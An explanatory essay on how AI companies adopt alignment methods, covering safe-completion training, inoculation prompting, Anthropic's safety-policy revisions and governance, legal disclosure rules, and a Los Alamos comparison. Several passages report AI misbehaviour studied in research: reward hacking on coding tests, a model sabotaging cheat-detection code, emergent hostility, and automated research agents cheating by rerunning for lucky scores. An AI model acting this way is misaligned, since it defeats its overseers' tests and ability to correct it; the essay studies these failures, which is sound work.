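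Safe-completion training rewards a model for what its answer contains. One grader scores the answer's safety and another scores its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. For example, a complete answer to a risky question might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give this answer. A refusal can also earn a good score if the model explains why it is refusing and suggests a safe alternative.

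OpenAI kept both stages of deliberative alignment, the method it had used for o3, and mainly changed the reward in the second stage, reinforcement learning.

The company also had to rewrite its content policy. Under its old policy on illicit behaviour, a model refused any request that closely resembled asking for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, which would have ruled out many of the partial answers that the new method rewards. Under the new policy, the test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier. A team that controlled the training but not the content policy could not have made this change alone.

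The best evidence for safe-completion training comes from a controlled experiment. OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version refused. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activities, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

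An automated grader assigned these safety scores by applying OpenAI's own policy, presumably in its new form, which gave an advantage to a method designed around that policy. People who had not seen the policy also compared the two versions. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the others, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%.

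GPT-5 improved more than the experimental model. Its reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers about biological risks as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the training method. In the controlled experiment, the new method made answers about biological risks more helpful but no safer.

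OpenAI published *From hard refusals to safe-completions* on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. The paper doesn't date its controlled experiment, so outsiders can't calculate how long OpenAI took to adopt the method after testing it. OpenAI tends to change methods when it changes models. It used Rule-Based Rewards for GPT-4, according to the paper, then deliberative alignment for o1 and o3, and then safe completions for GPT-5. A new model needs new post-training anyway, so switching at that point discards little finished work. The drawback is that people keep using models trained the old way until the next one is ready.

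### Inoculation prompting

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, as when a coding model writes a program that returns the expected answers for the test cases and fails on everything else. Tests that prevent this are difficult and sometimes impossible to write. Inoculation prompting keeps the existing test but adds an instruction to the training prompt that requests or allows the bad behaviour. Developers remove this instruction when the model goes into use. A model that cheats when told to may learn only to follow that instruction, rather than learning to cheat in general as it might if it cheated without being told.

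Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting and published it in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on coding examples in which every solution cheated. When they added an instruction to the training prompts to write code that would pass only the given test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems properly than a model trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also did better than it had before the training.

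The method worked in three other settings too, but its success depended on the wording. In one sycophancy test, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Wichers and colleagues also found that two of six models became more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, but reward hacking is a bigger concern in reinforcement learning, where a model discovers the cheats for itself.

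The other group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, showed in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) how selective the effect can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, often still in capitals. They then trained it on insecure code, which usually also makes a model hostile in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example removed almost all of the wider hostility, though the model still wrote insecure code. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

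In November 2025, Anthropic reported a reinforcement learning experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training programme. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on almost every task. Anthropic said it had started using the technique to train Claude, as a backstop for any cheating its other measures miss.

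Less than two months passed between the October papers and this announcement. Adoption may actually have taken more or less time than that, because Anthropic didn't say when its own tests first succeeded or when production use began. Some of Wichers's co-authors worked at Anthropic, so the company could have known about the method before publication. The technique was also easy to accept because it only adds words to the prompts and needs no new data or change to the training objective.

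Tan and colleagues noticed that some system prompts could bring the misalignment back after inoculation prompting. *Conditional misalignment*, published in April 2026, reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers even under some harmless system prompts, so a standard test without those prompts can miss the problem. Claude wasn't trained on examples of insecure code, so the result doesn't show that it has the same flaw. But companies that adopted the method in 2025 have good reason to test it again.

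### Changes that companies don't publish

Outside testers sometimes reveal a change that a company might not have written about. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a correction OpenAI made shortly before launching the model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier models. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected model refused every such request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the correction restored a second layer of protection behind the filters.

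| Change | Interval on record | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | About 5 days | Start of release to end of rollback |
| Safe completions | None | |
| Inoculation prompting | Under 2 months | First papers to announced use in training Claude |
| Refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra | 7 days | Tester's preliminary findings to updated versions |

None of these intervals is a full adoption lag, and they are a poor guide to how long a typical change takes. Companies mostly publish the changes they made, and a company that rejected a good method or delayed it for a year has little reason to say so. OpenAI's paper on alignment midtraining is a partial exception, since it reported that most of the benefit faded after reasoning training. Even the GPT-4o update might have attracted little notice if it had worked. OpenAI didn't announce it in advance because it expected the changes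 to be subtle, and later admitted that it had said too little in the release notes.

### When methods arrive faster

People came up with the new method in all three of the 2025 cases. AI agents can now produce candidate methods much faster. In the August 2026 study that found fixes for ten alignment failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one processor, and used the model's score to choose its next attempt. The agents produced 1,601 methods.

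For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six researchers closed an average of 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the researchers could not. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it will include some luck. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, and the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

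If inventing becomes this easy, choosing among the inventions might become the slow step. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could make those choices. They asked ten safety researchers to score proposals for experiments and kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for other human experts. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of models is unreliable, but there is no sign that newer ones are catching up.

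People find these judgements difficult too. Before discussing the proposals with a colleague, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on pairs that answered the same question. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the judgements they felt strongly confident about. The 77% figure comes from a further selection of the clearest cases. Four researchers each spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal. At that rate, reviewing all 1,601 of the agents' methods would take nearly 1,070 person-hours, or about 27 weeks of work for one person, and many of the verdicts would still be unreliable.

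However, the people who ran the August study did not have to read all 1,601 methods, because benchmark scores had already ranked them. TASTE requires a judgement before anyone has run an experiment. If an experiment takes half an hour on one processor, a project can try every idea instead of judging them first. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls judging an idea before spending time and computing power on it "a fundamental bottleneck", but it limits progress much less when experiments are quick and need little computing power.

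Models also do better when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed research problem while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the uncertainty ranges from almost no advantage to more than four times the efficiency. Still, this result makes it hard to argue that AI lacks research judgement in general. Some of the failures on TASTE also look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the pairs it affected, though there were only 18 of them.

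Judging therefore seems likely to become the slow step for some methods but not for others. Computers can do most of the sorting of methods when a trusted benchmark can detect the failure with little compute. Judging will be slow where the only convincing test is a long run on the main model, or where nobody has a good measure of the failure. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's release process lacked a good measure of flattery by its models. None of these studies measures how well a person or a model can decide whether a finished method is ready for a production system, the decision that matters most for adoption lag.

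Benchmark results also require human judgment. Chen and colleagues automatically rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Even so, scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The check did not reject these methods because its sample was too small to reliably detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. Someone would have to decide whether such a loss is acceptable in a product, and an engineer responsible for the product might disagree with a safety researcher. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning a model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the winning methods depended on this, but a project that relied on such agents would need someone to keep checking for cheating.

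### Stopping between steps

Under some plans for making advanced AI safe, developers would use each generation of AI to help align the next, check the result, and then give the new generation more of the research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could produce badly misleading safety cases even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. People would then mistake a dangerous model for a safe one, and reviewers' approval would be weak evidence of safety.

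In his 2023 essay *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" Is Organizationally Hard*, Raymond Arnold pointed out that plans for carefully bootstrapped alignment rest on a rarely stated assumption that the organisation will actually use its safety techniques every time, and will pause if the next step looks too dangerous. A pause might last months or years, during which rivals could move ahead and staff who joined to build new systems would have less to do. Arnold thinks a company needs habits like those of well-run hospitals or nuclear plants, and can't acquire them quickly once a crisis begins.

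The GPT-4o launch is a small piece of evidence for his view. OpenAI would have lost little by holding the update back and keeping the existing model running, but it gave more weight to good numbers than to doubts that nobody could measure. But the company restored the old model within days, and it changed GPT-6.2 Astra before release when a tester found a fault. In both cases people could see the problem and the remedy was quick. Stopping a large training run for months because of an unconfirmed worry would be much harder, and there is no public example of a company doing so. Written safety policies are partly an attempt to commit companies to such a pause before they face the choice.

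## How Anthropic revises its safety policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The company dates each version and gives reasons for the changes, so the policy is an unusually full record of an AI developer changing its own safety rules.

Anthropic's safety policy covers catastrophic risks. It sets out how the company assesses its models, which protections it promises and who decides whether to go ahead, but it doesn't fix training methods. Anthropic didn't issue a new version of the policy when it began using inoculation prompting in 2025. A company could therefore revise its safety policy quickly and still be slow to adopt a better alignment technique, or the other way round.

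Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its safeguards, including its alignment work. It can change a safeguard as long as it reports any noteworthy change, usually in the next report, and tries hard not to raise the risk significantly. This rule doesn't require advance approval, but outsiders might not learn of a change for six months.

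In another clause, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard reduces the main risks much better than its own, at a similar or lower cost. It sets no deadline and doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up. The clause covers only safeguards that a competitor already uses, so a technique that exists only in a research paper wouldn't trigger it.

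### Nine versions in under three years

| Version | In force from | Days since the previous version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | More flexible tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New capability thresholds |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
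| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer wording on AI research and on pausing |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More review powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | New threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December 2026 but still listed version 3.4 as current. By then, version 3.4 had been in force for 147 days, much longer than any other 3.x version had lasted.

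The shorter intervals in 2026 don't prove that approval became faster. Version 3.0 was a new document, and the four revisions that followed were much smaller. Anthropic also rarely discloses when somebody first suggested a change, so outsiders usually can't measure how long it took to adopt. Version 3.1 allows a rough estimate. Anthropic says readers pointed out two unclear passages after version 3.0 appeared, and the company published clearer wording 37 days after that release, so noticing the problem, agreeing on new text and approving it took at most 37 days. That is quick for a document that needs the board's approval, but nobody had much reason to object to a clarification.

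### Who has to agree

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes, and the company consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to help the company balance profit against its public mission.

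On paper, the chief executive, the officer and the board are the three veto players. The officer's veto may be weak in practice if the chief executive can appoint a replacement. The Trust has no veto, because the company only has to consult it. The chief executive and the officer are also the agenda setters under this procedure. A board that wanted a stricter policy could reject their proposals, but to get its own version adopted it would have to persuade or replace the chief executive.

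The Trust has more influence than this count suggests because it elects four of the seven directors. In October 2026, however, one of those four seats was empty, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explained on the forum LessWrong. The three directors not elected by the Trust were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president), and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

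If the Trust's three directors had opposed a revision that the other three supported, Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of his own proposal. If the Trust had filled the empty seat with somebody who agreed with its other directors, the revision would have failed by four votes to three. Directors don't have to vote as the Trust wishes, although it can generally remove the ones it elected. If they do share its views, giving the Trust its own veto would change little, because the board would already block the revisions the Trust opposed.

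Anthropic has also given the Trust some control over outside reviews of its Risk Reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the company to consult the Trust when choosing outside experts to review a report. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice, and the Trust can request an outside review itself.

| Decision | Who must agree | The Trust's role |
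|---|---|---|
| Revise the policy | Chief executive, officer, board | The company consults it |
| Approve an ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive, officer | It receives the report afterwards |
| Approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Chief executive, officer, board, Trust | Veto |
| Choose outside reviewers | The company, Trust | Veto |

The third row covers cases where Anthropic argues that its models add little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the number of veto players rises from two to four. The extra vetoes are sensible, since a company could use the argument to justify almost any release. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, and a chief executive in a hurry would have an incentive to draft the report so that the argument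 seemed minor.

### What the share offering changed

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The offering changed who elects some of the directors who vote on revisions to the policy, but the procedure for revising it stayed the same.

Before the offering, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders elected one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the offering, describes a new arrangement in which the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. The founders therefore control three seats and the Trust controls four.

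Unlike the Trust's control, which has no expiry date, the founders' control could end. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the special share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

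The Trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report, says one of the Trust's four directors is "designated". If the Trust nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Without the designated director, the Trust would be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders.

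Shareholders may have a further override. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public in early October, but loops presumed that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. Anyone counting veto players from the published policy alone would miss both possibilities.

The offering's main effect on the safety policy is that public shareholders have almost no say in it. They can't vote to weaken the policy for profit or to strengthen it. They can still sell their shares, and a falling price might influence the founders and employees, who own shares too.

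Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its four trustees in October were a health charity executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. They would probably need help judging a technical case that a model is safe. Their power to approve outside reviewers may therefore be more useful than another right to be consulted, because it gives them advice that doesn't come from the company's managers.

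### From fixed safeguards to arguments

The first version of the policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards required at each one. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

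Safety policies can contain method rules, which specify the technique to be used, and outcome rules, which specify the result required. A method rule gives everyone who must approve the policy a veto over technical details. Engineers who find a better test need a new policy if the current one names the test, but they can switch without asking the board if it specifies only what the test must establish.

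Anthropic's safety policy named placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy. In 2024, staff replaced them with tasks they thought were better. The policy was ambiguous, and on one reading they should have revised it first. Anthropic listed this among a few instances where it had not met the full letter of its own rules. Staff had also finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and they said the extra time let them do the work better. In another case, the policy called for a sixfold safety buffer that existing techniques could not confidently measure.

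Version 2.0 replaced many of these method rules. Anthropic no longer had to run tests named in advance, but it had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic made this change because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The board could still veto the policy, but not the technical details. Anthropic also extended the interval between full evaluations to six months and began to specify the standard some safeguards had to meet instead of listing the controls.

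Version 3.0 went further by dropping the lists of required safeguards for future models, which Anthropic now calls "overly rigid". It recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic promises to delay development until it can meet this standard, or match its rivals' safety, only in certain circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead with a model capable of automating AI research, or when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Otherwise, the company commits to publishing Risk Reports that explain its view of the danger and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

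Anthropic also began setting public safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as goals it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example from February 2026. The company wanted an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters and match everything that outside participants in its bug bounty programme could find. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 but didn't specify the method. Staff built an automated system, compared its findings with those of bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. A goal like this lets engineers change technique as often as they want, though Anthropic judges its own success.

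Some rules still combine a method with an outcome. For models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifier filters at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. It can change the details if the protection stays as strong, so engineers can replace one filter with a better one. But a method that used no filters might conflict with the policy's wording.

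### The case for dropping the fixed levels

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused to build safeguards while its competitors continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, but every leading company could make it, and if they all did, none would be the first to pause.

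The levels were also hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Under a fixed rule, a single uncertain finding can trigger expensive duties, which gives the people who interpret the tests a reason to decide that a model is still just below the threshold.

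Anthropic had already promised to publish an analysis of sabotage risks for any model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 made broader reports a routine requirement. Staff can now describe a worrying result without having to declare that the company has crossed a threshold, which should make it easier for them to be candid.

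The drawback of requiring a strong argument is that judging one takes more discretion than checking a list. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. The requirement lets a project adopt a better technique without revising its policy, but it also lets the project keep a poor one if somebody can defend it persuasively enough in writing.

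### Promises that the company can rewrite

Critics object that a promise is worth little if the company that made it can rewrite it. The pause in the first policy was meant for a time when stopping would be expensive, which is when the company would be most tempted to change the rule. Anthropic replaced that policy's central commitment after about two and a half years.

The dates of some smaller revisions strengthen the objection. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third-level security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The company explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. This may well be right, but when a company changes a rule a week before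 first applying it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was fixing a mistake or making the rule easier to meet.

Anthropic has also repeatedly redefined its threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, the company's models cross it if they could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress speeds up dramatically and automation is a likely cause. Constant or slowing progress would not count as such a speed-up, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define in a measurable way, and the new version is more precise. It also lets the company treat a large contribution from AI as below the threshold.

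Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, replied to the broader complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the day version 3.0 appeared. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

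He is right about the text, but some people may have joined Anthropic partly because of that impression. Policies of this kind also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI.

Anthropic's safety policy can still constrain the company somewhat, even though the company can revise it. The chief executive needs the board's approval for changes, and the company has to publish each new version with a record of what changed, so it can't weaken the policy in secret. But it can publish the new text on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object. Anthropic could require 60 days' public notice before loosening the policy and still strengthen it immediately. The board would then have to decide which changes count as loosening, and those decisions could be disputed, as the new research threshold shows.

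In November 2026, Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its fixed rule for pausing. Version 3.1 of its safety policy had only made clear that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The chief executive describes Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps that he hopes to formalise (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

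The pause supports Karnofsky's side of the dispute, since Anthropic held models back without a fixed rule requiring it to. It also surprised Mowshowitz, who had concluded from the company's filing a month earlier that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. But a pause in general releases needn't interrupt any training, and Amodei still thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The company can also end the pause when it chooses. The pause will be much stronger evidence if it continues after a rival releases a better model.

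### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies, and each can revise its own without an outsider's consent. If OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework the same way it makes decisions about safeguards, the company's leaders are the main people who can block a change. The framework's April 2025 version allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the reduction.

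OpenAI has a stronger formal check on individual releases than Anthropic. Under commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, a safety committee of its controlling nonprofit can halt the release of a model. Anthropic's Trust can do this directly only when a Risk Report requires its approval. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review decisions under its Frontier Safety Framework, but their power to halt a release is unclear. Of the three companies, Anthropic has the clearest published procedure for amending its policy, so its vetoes are easier to count, though not necessarily stronger.

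### What the law requires when a policy changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer doesn't need the state's permission to make a material change, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law makes breaking a published framework riskier, because the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This gives companies a reason to write frameworks they can easily follow. Anthropic keeps separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a change to the voluntary policy may leave the legally enforceable framework unchanged.

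New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same rule for changes. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside body would have enforced this rule on outcomes, which could have worked like a veto over some releases. The governor and legislature dropped it from the final version and kept the duty to disclose.

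The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory that revises its safety framework must record how and why, and give the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming the change. It must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months. A revision can take effect without the AI Office's approval, but the office can demand information under the Act and, as a last resort, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A company that expected such action might consult the office before a major change, which would give the office some of the influence of a veto player.

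None of these duties should delay a better alignment technique by much, since a company can adopt it first and explain it afterwards. If the company's framework names a particular technique, replacing it could count as a material change that the company has to justify in public. If the framework states only the required result, engineers can usually switch techniques without revising it.

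## Los Alamos in 1944: replacing a failed design

AI companies have published very little about dropping a failed technique midway through a project. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, left a much fuller record of doing so. In July 1944 its leaders abandoned their planned plutonium weapon because measurements showed it couldn't work. Within weeks they reorganised the laboratory around a rival approach, which they tested successfully a year later.

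The Los Alamos laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Other sites produced uranium and plutonium for the bomb. The laboratory expected to use each material in a type of weapon called the gun, and kept a second type, called implosion, as a backup.

### Who could decide

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist, directed the laboratory and answered to Groves, as Hawkins (1961) explains in *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official history. James Conant, a chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, was Groves's technical adviser.

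Groves was a member of the Military Policy Committee that supervised him. The committee described him in a report as "in executive charge of the work". A Top Policy Group above the committee kept authority over broad policy, and President Roosevelt approved the main construction programme in December 1942.

The laboratory also had a governing board of Oppenheimer, the division leaders and a few others. Hawkins describes its responsibility as parallel to the director's, so at first it may have had something close to a veto. But it spent about two-thirds of its first eight months on matters such as housing and salaries. By mid-1944 it was overburdened, and Oppenheimer replaced it with two boards that could only advise him.

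| Person or body | Role in July 1944 | Power to block the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Directed the laboratory | Yes |
| Groves | Ran the whole project | Yes |
| Conant | Advised Groves | Only by persuading Groves |
| Military Policy Committee | Supervised Groves | Probably, though Groves sat on it |
| Governing board | Helped set laboratory policy | Doubtful |
| University of California | Held the laboratory's contract | No, because security rules kept it out of policy |

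Groves had a real veto, since Oppenheimer later needed his permission to test the new weapon, and Groves gave it reluctantly because of the expense. But in July 1944 the two men wanted the same thing, and the status quo had become worthless to both. According to veto-player theory, change is about as easy as it can be under those conditions.

### From one group to two divisions

The physicist Seth Neddermeyer began experiments on implosion in April 1943, with little support from his colleagues. Navy Captain William Parsons, who led the ordnance division, gave the work a low priority because the gun design was more familiar. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history of the project (Jones, 1985), calls implosion a "dark horse" at this stage.

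The prospects for implosion changed in the second half of 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann visited and argued that it could save months if the laboratory solved certain problems. Oppenheimer and the governing board expanded the implosion programme that autumn. Groves and Conant presented its advantages to the Military Policy Committee in early November, after the laboratory had decided to expand it.

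Parsons and Neddermeyer did not get along, so Oppenheimer gave the implosion work to George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist and explosives expert. Groves also sent an adviser, Richard Tolman, to check whether the laboratory had the staff and facilities for the work. Tolman found that it had made considerable progress in moving people to implosion, although Oppenheimer was not ready to give up the plutonium gun. The American Institute of Physics's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists one implosion group in the ordnance division in June 1943 and about four a year later.

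The first plutonium made in a reactor reached Los Alamos in April 1944. The laboratory's radioactivity group found that the gun would probably fail with this plutonium, and kept checking until July without getting a better result. Oppenheimer wrote to Conant about the problem on 11 July. Six days later, Conant, Oppenheimer and Groves met four colleagues in Chicago. Oppenheimer was the only member of the governing board at the meeting. They could have kept the gun by purifying the plutonium further, but the plant for this would have taken many months to build, so they suspended work on the plutonium gun at once.

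The next day, he wrote to Groves proposing a precaution, because the results were new and the laboratory might have misread them. The work would stop in a way that let the laboratory resume it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month. No essential people or equipment would leave the project in that time. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes this letter as an example of how hard it is to manage competing approaches. An AI project that drops a technique because of a recent test could copy this safeguard with little effort.

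Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory's resources to implosion in two weeks, according to Lenfle. The Department of Energy dates the reorganisation to July and Hawkins dates it to August, so it probably began in one month and ended in the next. Two new divisions worked on implosion, one under Kistiakowsky and the other under the physicist Robert Bacher, and most of the remaining divisions supported them.

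The people who had worked on the gun kept their jobs. Parsons kept the ordnance division and became an associate director, and work on the uranium gun continued as before. Neddermeyer, who had lost control of implosion, led a group in Bacher's division. This may have limited escalation of commitment, since nobody had to defend the old plan to keep a job.

On 7 August, Groves gave General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a new timetable, with the first implosion weapons due between March and June 1945 if the experiments went well. The experiments went slowly, and Groves and Conant were still discouraged in December. The laboratory also kept changing its committees. The new 16-member Technical Board could not keep up with the work and stopped meeting. Smaller specialist committees took over, including the "Cowpuncher Committee", which directed the whole implosion programme from March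 1945. The laboratory tested an implosion device on 16 July 1945.

| Step | Dates | Approximate days |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that the old plan would fail | April to 11 July 1944 | 90 |
| Deciding to drop it | 11 to 17 July 1944 | 6 |
| Reorganising the laboratory | From 17 July 1944 | 14 |
| Developing and testing the replacement | To 16 July 1945 | 350 |

Los Alamos committed itself to implosion 364 days before the test that validated it, so the interval is not an adoption lag in the usual sense. In the summer of 1944, according to the Department of Energy, an implosion weapon "looked like a long shot". An AI project could face the same situation if a test discredited its main alignment technique before a replacement was ready, though unlike Los Alamos it might have the option of stopping.

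### The economics of a second approach

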